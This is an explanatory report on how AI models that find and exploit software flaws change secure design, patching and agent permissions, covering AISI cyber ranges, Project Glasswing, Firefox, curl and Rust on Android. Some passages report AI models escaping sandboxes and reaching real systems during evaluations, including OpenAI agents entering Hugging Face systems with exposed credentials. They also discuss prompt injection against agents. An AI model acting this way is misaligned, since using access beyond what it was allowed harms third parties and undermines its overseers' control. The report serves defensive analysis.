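# How AI systems that can probe infrastructure change secure software design and permissions for automated agents

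## How AI finds software flaws, and the security ideas this puts to the test

Software security means preventing people from using a computer system in ways its owner never meant to allow. For most of its history, attacking and defending systems was slow work that few people could do well. During 2026, AI models took over a good deal of it. The best of them now find flaws in programs and networks and turn them into working attacks within hours or days, for tens or hundreds of dollars. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that this progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The change affects how developers make software safe as delivered, how much access companies give to automated programs that act for them, and what checks code must pass before it goes into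 use.

### From flaw to fix

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. For example, if a hospital website lets patients look up their appointments but does not check which patient is asking, anyone can read anyone else's appointments. The missing check is a vulnerability. An *exploit* is a working method of using a vulnerability. Some vulnerabilities are much harder to exploit than others. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University describes some exploits that take a few lines of code and others that have to steer a program's memory through a series of exact states. A *credential* is a password, key or token that proves to a system who is asking. Someone with a stolen credential may not need an exploit, since the system will treat them as the owner.

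A researcher, an attacker or the software maker's own staff may discover a vulnerability. As long as the maker doesn't know about it, it is a *zero-day*, and no fix exists. A well-meaning finder tells the maker, normally in private, and withholds the details from others for an agreed period, often 90 days, while the maker writes a *patch*, a change to the code that removes the flaw. Once the patch is released, everyone who runs the software still has to install it. Until they do, they remain vulnerable and may even be at greater risk than before, because attackers can use the published fix to work out roughly where the flaw was. The time between the release of a fix and its installation on a given system is the *patch gap*.

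Writing a good patch is difficult because it has to cover every path through the program that leads to the flaw, without breaking or slowing anything else. CSET warns against fixes that block one exploit but leave the underlying cause in place, so that a slightly different exploit still works. Developers also can't rely on searching until no flaws are left. CSET points to two old results in computer science, the halting problem and Rice's theorem, which imply that no algorithm can decide, for arbitrary programs, whether some path leads to an exploitable state. Programmers can still prove things about particular programs, but a search that finds nothing doesn't show that a program is safe, whether a person or a model ran it.

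### What AI adds

People have used automated tools to search for vulnerabilities for decades. A *fuzzer* feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs and watches for crashes, while *static analysis* inspects code without running it. Both need an expert to set them up and interpret the output, and AI is now used largely to do the expert's part.

AI finds software flaws as an *agent*, a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a shell (a text window for giving a computer commands), a browser or a company's internal services. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model that calls tools repeatedly in a loop. According to CSET, an agent looking for bugs reads a software library, writes test programs for it, runs a fuzzer, interprets the results and uses them to decide where to look next.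 It may also propose a fix at the end.

The obvious advantage of AI is scale. Most newly found vulnerabilities are variants of known ones, as CSET points out, so a model trained on many past examples can search millions of lines of code for similar flaws. An agent's ability to test its guesses by running the program probably matters more. A tool that only reads code produces a long list of suspected flaws, many of them false, and somebody has to check each one. An agent can rule out many of the false ones itself. It can also combine several small weaknesses, none of which would worry anyone alone, into one route through a network.

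An AI system can keep searching for flaws for as long as someone pays for the computing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that results were still improving when the model reached its budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

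CSET described an earlier generation of models, which could not produce the most complex exploits in one go, but that limit is now out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, needs no step-by-step human help to discover zero-days in a wide range of well-defended systems and write new kinds of exploit for them, provided it has suitable tools and access.

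### How capable the models are in late 2026

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest *cyber range* so far. A cyber range is a simulated network that a model has to attack by itself, and this one imitates the office network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike in earlier ranges, the builders left no weak route for the models to find. GPT-6 Astra still got through in all 11 of its completed runs and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, the institute reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). By Constantin's account, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 in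 computing. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

These numbers may not carry over to a real company. AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit such work in the public version of the model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes other differences between the test and a real company's network. The test network had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding, so the test can't show whether the models would have escaped notice. Fifteen hours is a long time to go unnoticed, and a live team might have cut many of the runs short. The network also had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but less to navigate.

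A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining an initial foothold. The 12 out of 12 result therefore mostly measures what a model can do once it is inside. AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling".

In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. That range had no active defenders either, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The two ranges differ too much to show a rate of progress, but AISI has tried to estimate one by other means. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 the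 institute thought cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 it had cut the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too.

Results on real software are less lopsided. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security, runs a suite of challenges called FrontierCyber on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra left most of the challenges unsolved, but it already has a successor. Irregular did this work with OpenAI. The number of solved challenges is a better measure of the change between models than of the danger to any particular company.

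OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical", the highest level on its own scale. Before the release, OpenAI had explained that a model reaches this level if it can either find zero-days of every severity and build working exploits for them in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. AISI thinks Zero Energy supports the rating.

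AISI has not yet published Zero Energy results for any other company's models, so there is no direct comparison with Anthropic's. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 matched or beat Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests. According to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026), the company reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, which followed in November, is better at finding vulnerabilities and escapes less often from *sandboxes*, environments that restrict what code running in them can reach. These results come from the developer's own controlled tests, and the sandbox result reflects the model's tendency to escape rather than its ability to do so.

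### Principles from a time of scarce attackers

Much of what defenders do about attacks goes back to *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder of MIT. Security engineers still teach its design principles. One of these, *least privilege*, is that a person or program gets only the access its current task needs. For example, a hospital's program for printing appointment letters can read names and addresses but not diagnoses.

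Saltzer and Schroeder's "fail-safe defaults" led to the demand that software be *secure by default*, meaning safe without the user having to change any settings. A new file-sharing account, for example, keeps each folder private until the owner shares it. They reasoned that if a system refuses everything except what has been expressly allowed, a mistake locks out someone entitled to access, who then complains. If the system instead allows everything except a list of forbidden things, a mistake lets a stranger in, and nobody may notice.

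*Defence in depth* means using several independent safeguards for one purpose, so that one failure isn't enough to cause a breach. For example, a thief who has a nurse's password still needs the nurse's phone to log in. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for a similar principle, which they called separation of privilege, and compared it to a safe-deposit box that opens only with two keys.

None of this depends on the attacker being slow or unskilled, but much of the practice that grew up around it does. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed the *work factor*, which compares the effort needed to get past a safeguard with the resources of the likely attacker. Their example was a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. A person who types one guess every five seconds needs about 26 days to try them all and will probably give up. A computer that tries a million a second needs less than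 half a second. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of the work factor and listed it among the principles that apply only imperfectly to computers.

Borah (2026), in *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity*, argues that organisations have relied on this sort of protection far more than they realised. Borah calls it "friction", meaning that experts were scarce and applying their expertise took time. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw that had been in the FreeBSD operating system for 17 years. Borah estimates that finding such a flaw used to take a top researcher weeks, and now takes a model a few hours and a few dollars' worth of computing. Borah works for Akto, which sells security products for AI agents, and so has an interest in raising alarm. But the point about friction seems right, and some independent evidence supports the part about skill.

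Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Security teams used to judge how dangerous an attacker was partly by counting the different techniques the attacker used. Among these accounts, the least skilled used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20, so the count now barely separates them. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. These findings are hard to generalise to all attackers because the sample includes only Anthropic users whose accounts had enough detail to assess, and the ratings come from the company's own scoring system.

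In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. That might mean that the restrictions on the strongest models are working, or that attackers have been slow to change their habits.

### Software that AI will probe, and agents that can probe

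Developers now have to build software assuming that AI will search it for flaws. They control the code, so they can run the same models on it before outside attackers do, as Anthropic's Project Glasswing allows selected organisations to do. They can also help users close the patch gap and choose designs that leave fewer flaws to find. Martin reports that Dave Chismon of the NCSC doubts this evens things out, arguing that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. This may be because an attacker loses little when an attempt fails, while a defender's agent that makes a mistake on a live system can take down the service it was meant to protect.

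Limiting an agent that can itself probe systems is a separate problem. A company that gives an agent a shell and a few credentials to fix bugs is deliberately giving it the kind of head start that the Zero Energy models got by accident. This can go wrong even if nobody intends harm. Martin writes that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. After OpenAI's agents got into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI tightened its isolation and later put all tool-using work by its Astra models under monitoring that alerts people who can stop it.

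Least privilege is the natural remedy, but it is hard to apply to agents. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. An agent has only a request in ordinary language to work from. If a user asks it to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service where programmers track their work, the agent needs to open that issue and write in the comment box, and should have access to nothing else. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, and by then it may have read text that strangers wrote. That text could include a *prompt injection*, which is text placed in material an agent reads that the agent then treats as an instruction. Wiping the agent's memory before each new task is secure but discards useful context.

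Developers also train models to ignore such text. This helps a great deal, but a trained model resists only with some probability, whereas older safeguards applied a fixed rule. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a gatekeeper that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, which leaves an attacker free to look for the remaining 1%. In OpenAI's automated tests, GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of prompt injections hidden in third-party content, up from 96.23%. If each attempt were independent and had the same chance of success, an attacker with 1,000 tries would have a 1 − 0.9979^1000, or about 88%, chance of getting at least one through. This figure is only an illustration, because real attempts aren't independent and a deployed system has other safeguards around the model. But an attacker who can automate the attempts has little reason to stop at the first failure. Christodorescu and colleagues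 therefore want firm limits outside the model, set by ordinary software that enforces the same rule every time. They suspect that provable defences resting on the model itself may be impossible.

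## Project Glasswing and Firefox: finding flaws faster than they can be fixed

In spring 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale and gave it to organisations whose software many others depend on. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the programme began on 7 April with eleven outside partners: Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, which run much of the world's cloud computing; the hardware makers Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

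The model had already found long-standing flaws that older methods had missed. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers to power, water and healthcare systems (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards, three months later. On 6 October Anthropic opened a broader scheme with three tiers of access, which security teams can apply for. All three include its most capable models, and the original Glasswing members are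 moving into one of the tiers.

### From suspected flaw to released fix

By 22 May the partners, then about 50, had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Anthropic withheld most details to protect users who didn't have fixes yet, so outsiders couldn't check the total or tell how many flaws the partners had fixed.

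Anthropic publishes counts for each stage of its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, which makes that scan easier to follow. By the same date, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and agreed with the high or critical rating for 1,094 (62.4%). Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, and 75 of those had fixes. It had another 827 confirmed flaws still to report.

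Anthropic concluded that progress is now limited by how fast flaws can be checked, reported and patched, rather than how fast they can be found. It gave three reasons for the low number of fixes: most reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers were overloaded. Several maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) found it odd that almost nothing had been patched, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they couldn't check. He also rejected the common view that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

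Later figures can be used to test Anthropic's reasons. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) preserves the totals for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November. Both sets cover flaws of every severity.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
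| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Fixes that Anthropic knows of | 97 | 629 |

Over those 164 days, Anthropic's total rose by about 21 reports a day, while known fixes rose by about 3 a day. Reported flaws without a known fix nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. The 90-day period can no longer explain most of this, since it had ended by late August for everything reported in May. Overload now seems to explain more of the backlog than it did in spring.

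But not all of the 4,458 are dangerous holes. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an outside check, so some are false alarms. Maintainers also decline to fix some real flaws, for example because they are in code that nobody can normally reach. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that several totals fell between October and November because the company found many duplicates among its own reports and stopped counting them. Maintainers had presumably already spent time on some of the duplicates.

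The share of findings that prove real also needs careful interpretation. By November, the outside firms had confirmed 94% of the suspected flaws they had reviewed, but they had reviewed only about a sixth of the total, and Anthropic sends them the most serious ones first. The 94% also includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers won't fix.

Anthropic has partly answered the complaint about secrecy. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description. Once it releases the description, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed. This can show that Anthropic had the finding when it published the hash, but not that the finding matters.

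While the backlog lasts, the flaws in it are still zero-days for the software's makers, and other people can find them. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, expects other researchers with AI tools to rediscover many of them, and worries that attackers will too.

Companies that repair their own code have moved faster than open-source projects. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a code-scanning product that Anthropic sells to businesses, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says the difference is largely because a business can tell its own staff to fix something, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers who first have to receive and understand a stranger's report.

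### How Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one release

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is the best-documented case of a software maker keeping up with the flaws AI finds. It had earlier looked for vulnerabilities with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, but those models only read the code and raised too many false alarms to be useful on a large scale. In early 2026, Anthropic's researchers brought Mozilla a set of bugs with tests to reproduce them. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* describes how its engineers confirmed the bugs and had fixes ready for Firefox 148, which repaired 22 security flaws found with Claude Opus 4.6.

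Mozilla then built its own system, which it describes in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Engineers, helped by automated signals, choose which parts of the code to search. The system starts many temporary virtual machines, each with an agent that is given a single file. Mozilla in effect tells the agent that the code contains a bug and asks it to find the bug and build a test for it. The agent then runs the test and drops the suspected bug if the test doesn't trigger it. Further steps remove duplicates, rate the severity of the remaining bugs and track each one until its fix reaches users.

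People still write the fixes, and more than 100 contributed code. Mozilla asks AI for a draft patch, but engineers usually can't use it directly and treat it as a model for their own. In TechCrunch's *How Anthropic's Mythos has rewritten Firefox's approach to cybersecurity*, Mozilla's Brian Grinstead said that one engineer wrote each patch and another reviewed it. "We have not found it to be automatable," he said.

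Firefox 150, released on 21 April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla usually fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month during 2025, and in February and March 2026 it fixed 60 to 70. In April it fixed 423, including the 271, 41 that outsiders reported and 111 that Mozilla found itself, roughly a third of them with older techniques such as fuzzing. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* describes the 271 as more than 20 times Mozilla's monthly average. By Mozilla's 2025 figures, it is about 9 to 14 times, and only the full 423 comes close to 20 times.

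Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the bug, not that anyone has a working attack. Mozilla generally rates bugs by the kind of crash they cause, and assumes that someone with enough time could exploit them. It would rather have its engineers fix bugs than find out which ones are harmless.

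Most of these bugs would not be enough on their own to take over a computer. Firefox runs each website in its own sandbox, so an attacker normally needs one flaw to take control inside the sandbox and another to get out. Mythos Preview was especially useful for finding the second kind, which fuzzers tend to miss. Grinstead said the model was finding more of these flaws than human researchers ever had, even though Mozilla pays its top rewards for them.

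By Mozilla's account, one older protection held completely. In earlier years, researchers had escaped the sandbox several times by tampering with certain shared objects in the browser's most trusted part. Mozilla changed the design so that nobody could alter those objects by default, rather than repairing each case. In the logs of the AI search, its engineers found many attempts to use this route, all of which had failed because the change had removed it entirely. Mozilla's staff found this more rewarding than fixing more bugs.

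### curl and the limits of a small team

Few projects can put 100 people on repairs. curl, a tool and code library for transferring data over the internet, has a small core team and no company or foundation behind it. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that the library has about thirty billion installations, including in phones, cars and medical devices.

During 2025, people sent curl so many vulnerability reports invented by AI that the project stopped paying rewards for reports on 1 February 2026. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), published in April, describes how reports then became much better and more frequent. A month later, in a post that Willison (2026) quotes in *The pressure*, Stenberg put the rate at more than one a day, double that of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. He was working more than ever, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours.

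Good reports are harder to deal with than bad ones because a maintainer can't discard them. On 5 June, the curl project had thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, already a record, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* letter (2026). A week later the number was eighteen, according to his next letter (2026). That week he also had a list of 22 issues from a security engineer at Trail of Bits, who had spent a week on curl in cooperation with OpenAI. The project had so far confirmed one of the 22 as a vulnerability.

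The maintainers then stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July, while continuing to support paying customers. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, wrote that the break was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers returned to reviewing improvements that had been waiting behind security work, and no emergency came up. Stenberg said nobody yet knew whether attackers had gained anything from the break, but he doubted it. The pause also did not address the reports themselves. In October curl brought a release forward to fix one serious flaw, only the third of that severity it had published since 2021, along with 21 lesser ones.

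On 26 October the project changed its rules again. It now keeps flaws private until there is a fix only if they are rated high or critical, and asks people to report the rest in its public issue tracker. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, notes that over 90% of reports in the last few years quickly proved to fall below the high rating. The maintainers hope that more people will help to assess reports and check fixes. They accept that attackers will have slightly longer to use the lesser flaws. They also raised the bar for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, because AI models often combine settings in ways that no real program would.

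The curl project had joined a free Anthropic service that scans open-source code, and on 5 November the service reported 45 vulnerabilities in one email. Anthropic had rated 44 of them low. The maintainers agreed that five were vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and said three were not bugs. The remaining report was backwards, and making the suggested change would have created the flaw it described.

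Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) pointed to real defects, but only 11% were vulnerabilities by curl's standards. These findings came from an automated service, and Anthropic's dashboard counts a different set, but they show that a very high share of findings can be "valid" while few lead to security fixes. A maintainer still has to spend time working out how each defect affects users, even when the effect is very small. Eleven of the reported bugs were still open when Stenberg wrote about them, and he was considering leaving the scheme if later findings were just as minor.

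### Can a code base run out of flaws?

The load on maintainers should eventually ease if AI is only working through a backlog of flaws that built up over decades, as Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, argues in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026). For years, he writes, browser makers tried to make exploits expensive because they didn't think they could eliminate them. An attacker needed only one flaw, and could pay an expert to search for months in places that automated tools couldn't cover. Holley says Mythos Preview finds every kind of flaw that people can find, so defenders can now cover those places too.

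Holley doubts that stronger models will discover kinds of flaws that nobody has thought of. Mozilla had seen no bug that a top human researcher couldn't have found, and Firefox is built in separate parts so that people can understand it. He concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can find them all.

This is true of a program that never changes, but Firefox and curl change every day. curl's developers make about 11 changes a day, and any of them can introduce a new flaw. Stenberg sees "no end" to the reports. Whenever curl announces vulnerabilities, people also immediately use AI tools to check whether the fixes missed anything and whether the same mistakes occur elsewhere. Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, responded to Holley by arguing for defence in depth, which doesn't rely on finding every flaw.

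Much of this disagreement is about rates, as a simple model shows. Suppose a program has S undiscovered flaws, and each month developers add a new ones while defenders find and fix a fraction r of the total. The number of flaws stops changing when S = a/r. If the program starts with 1,000 flaws, gains 10 a month and has a monthly fix rate of 20%, the total falls towards 50 and the number of fixes falls from 200 a month towards 10. These figures are invented, but in this model defenders fix most of the old flaws, as Holley says, and still have new ones to fix every month, as Stenberg says.

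Better models raise r, and faster coding raises a. Mozilla planned in May to scan each change as developers add it, which would lower a by catching flaws before release. Holley warns in a footnote that AI-written code could become too complicated for people to understand, so that flaws multiply as fast as anyone can find them. The calculation also treats all flaws as equally easy to find. If each new model can find some that the last one couldn't, fixes will come in waves, which may or may not get smaller.

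Firefox's later releases don't yet show that the number of flaws left to find is shrinking. In May, Mozilla said that there were still more to find. In July it released an emergency update for two critical flaws, for which Mozilla (2026) knew of public exploit code but no attacks. Mozilla (2026) lists 58 entries for the August release, Firefox 154, and credits people outside the organisation with nearly 50 of them. Outsiders had reported 41 of the bugs that Mozilla fixed in all of April. If the spring search had found most of the flaws, outsiders should have been finding fewer by August, unless many more of them were looking. It is quite likely that many more were, since five of the entries name a researcher at OpenAI.

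Part of the increase in reported Firefox vulnerabilities in 2026 comes from a change in how Mozilla counts them. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) reports that Firefox 159, released in October, fixed 167 vulnerabilities, 108 of them high severity. stack.watch's *Mozilla Firefox Open source web browser* counts 929 published Firefox vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, compared with 189 in all of 2025. But *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) explains that Mozilla used to group many of the memory bugs it found itself under one vulnerability number, and now lists each separately. In Firefox 150, three numbers covered 316 bugs.

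Mozilla also releases more often, with weekly scheduled updates starting with Firefox 151 (Meehan, 2026, *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151*) and full releases every two weeks from September (Mozilla, 2026, *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect*). Firefox 150 came four weeks after the previous release, so its 316 grouped bugs come to 79 a week. Firefox 159 came after two weeks and had 167, or about 84 a week. This rough comparison suggests that the rate was about as high six months later, but it ignores the smaller updates in between and the bugs in Firefox 150 that had their own numbers. Mozilla could have been using stronger models by then, so the same rate could mean that better searches were still finding old flaws or that developers were adding new ones.

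The age of each flaw would help distinguish these explanations. If few old flaws are left, scans should find fewer in code from before 2026, and a larger share of the remaining flaws should come from recent changes. If stronger models keep detecting flaws that earlier models could not, each one should find many more in old code that its predecessor had already searched. Mozilla could test this directly by scanning the same old version of Firefox with each new model.

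Some of the data is already public. curl's advisories give the range of versions that each flaw affects. For some of the Firefox flaws, Mozilla's August list shows which long-term editions contained them. One group of bugs was present in an edition from 2023. Another group is listed only for the ordinary edition. Those bugs may be newer, or Mozilla may have thought them too minor to fix in the older editions.

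Counts of fixes also don't measure whether users are safer, which depends on what attackers manage to do. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. In mid-November, stack.watch's copy had no Firefox entry added after October 2024. This is encouraging for Mozilla, although the list can't cover attacks nobody has noticed.

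## Android and Rust: a language that rules out a class of flaws

When Mozilla made certain shared objects in Firefox unchangeable, it blocked every attack that depended on changing them, including those nobody had thought of. The choice of programming language can rule out a much larger group of flaws in the same way. Google has been trying this on Android, its phone operating system, where developers now write much of the new code in Rust, a language designed to prevent mistakes in handling memory.

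### Reading past the end of a list

A running program keeps its data in memory, which works like a long row of numbered boxes. Suppose a weather program stores three temperatures in neighbouring boxes and mistakenly tries to read a fourth. In C, the language used for much of the older system software, nothing checks for this mistake by default, so the program reads the next box, which might hold part of a password. If it writes to that box instead, it overwrites whatever was there, and an attacker who can choose what it writes may be able to take control. Writing past the end of the space set aside for the data is called a *buffer overflow*. In another common mistake, *use after free*, a program releases a piece of memory and then keeps using it, although other data may be there by then.

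C++, which grew out of C, allows the same mistakes. *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) attributes roughly 70% of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Google's Chrome browser and Microsoft Windows to memory errors. Wallach, who runs a research programme on the problem at DARPA, the US military's research agency, lists twelve remedies already tried, including training, fuzzing and sandboxes.

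Rust is a *memory-safe language*, meaning its rules prevent most of these errors. Rust stores a list's length with the list. Cable (2026), in *The AI bugpocalypse is here. Now what?*, gives the example of a program that tries to get the fourth item of a three-item list and receives "None". The *compiler*, the tool that turns code into a working program, requires the programmer to decide what happens in that case. If the programmer writes code that assumes the item exists, the program stops before it reads anything. Rust catches use after free earlier, during compilation. The compiler tracks which part of the code owns each piece of memory and rejects any program in which another part could still use that memory after the owner has released it.

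A program that stops doesn't leak data, but it can still leave its users without service. Wallach traces a Cloudflare outage in November 2025 to Rust code that required a value that wasn't there.

### What changed on Android

Memory errors made up 76% of Android's reported vulnerabilities in 2019 and 35% in 2022, according to Google figures cited by Cable. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported in November 2025 that the share had fallen below 20% for the first time. The older figures cover only high- and critical-severity flaws in Android's security bulletins, so they may not be directly comparable with the latest one. The number of memory vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 by the time Google reported on it in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025), so the share did not shrink only because other kinds of flaw became more common.

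Google achieved this by writing more of Android's new code in Rust and leaving most of the old code alone. In 2025, its own Android developers added slightly more net lines of Rust than of C++. In the simple model used earlier for Firefox and curl, writing new code in Rust reduces *a*, the number of new flaws that developers add each month. The number of old flaws then falls as people find and fix them.

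Vander Stoep counts one potential memory vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust in Android, or 0.2 per million lines. Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 per million. A rate based on a single flaw is very uncertain. If flaws turn up at random, the true rate for Rust could be as high as about 1.1 per million lines, at the usual 95% confidence level, which would still be some 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++.

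Undiscovered flaws are a bigger problem for the comparison. People have been searching Android's C and C++ for many years, while most of its Rust dates from 2023 or later. Google also published these numbers before Claude Mythos Preview and its successors existed. A fairer test would scan Rust and C++ code of the same age and purpose with the same current model. Such a test might well narrow the gap, but it probably wouldn't close one this large.

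Google also found that Rust made development faster, which it had not expected. Its developers undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review and needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size.

To make the comparison fair, Google matched changes by size and counted only its own Android developers, many of whom write both languages, but it didn't assign the languages at random. If teams tend to choose Rust for new, self-contained components, and C++ changes more often go into old code with many connections to other parts, the C++ work would be harder in any language. Developers keen to learn Rust may also differ from those who aren't. Vander Stoep suspects that growing expertise explains part of the improvement in review times between 2023 and 2024, so a team just starting with Rust may not see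 the same results straight away.

### Cable's case for prevention

Jack Cable worked on *Secure by Design*, a 2023 US government paper that urged software makers to build products that resist common attacks. He now runs Corridor, which sells security for AI coding, so he has a commercial interest in prevention. He argues that almost all the flaws AI finds are new examples of old kinds. Buffer overflows are decades old, yet they rank second among the kinds of flaw on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities.

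A patch removes one flaw, whereas a memory-safe language also prevents flaws that nobody has found yet. Its rules don't weaken when attackers get a better AI model. Cable therefore thinks that rewriting a widely used library once can be better value than spending millions of dollars fixing its bugs one at a time.

He still wants people to look for bugs and fix them, and they will have to, because old code stays in use while developers write its replacement. Sandra Joyce, who heads Google's threat intelligence group, told a US congressional hearing in June 2026 that attackers may have the initiative in the short term.

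Cable's argument depends on most of the damage coming from kinds of flaw that developers already know how to prevent, even if AI can also discover new kinds. This is well supported for memory errors, but a flaw can be long known without being preventable by a language. For example, developers have known for decades about programs that fail to check who is asking for a record, and still have no language that prevents it.

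### Unsafe code and flaws of logic

Rust lets programmers mark a section of code as *unsafe*. In that section they can do some things that the compiler can't check, and they are responsible for getting them right. An operating system needs such code because it has to control hardware and exchange data with parts written in C.

About 4% of Android's 5 million lines of Rust, or 200,000 lines, are inside unsafe sections. At the historical rate for C and C++, these lines would contain about 200 memory vulnerabilities, but Google had found one. Google's numbers make it unlikely that unsafe sections undo much of Rust's benefit, as critics worry, or that unsafe Rust is worse than C, as some have suggested it could be. Vander Stoep points out that most of Rust's checks still apply inside an unsafe section, and that reviewers look at these sections more closely.

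The one flaw was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a library that reads images. Google caught it before any public release. Even if it had been released, attackers couldn't have exploited it on phones that use Scudo, Android's default system for allocating memory. Scudo puts protected gaps around large blocks of memory, so a program that writes past the end of one crashes instead of silently corrupting the memory next to it. The crash also helped Google find the flaw, but the crash reports didn't make clear that an overflow was the cause, which slowed the response until Google improved them.

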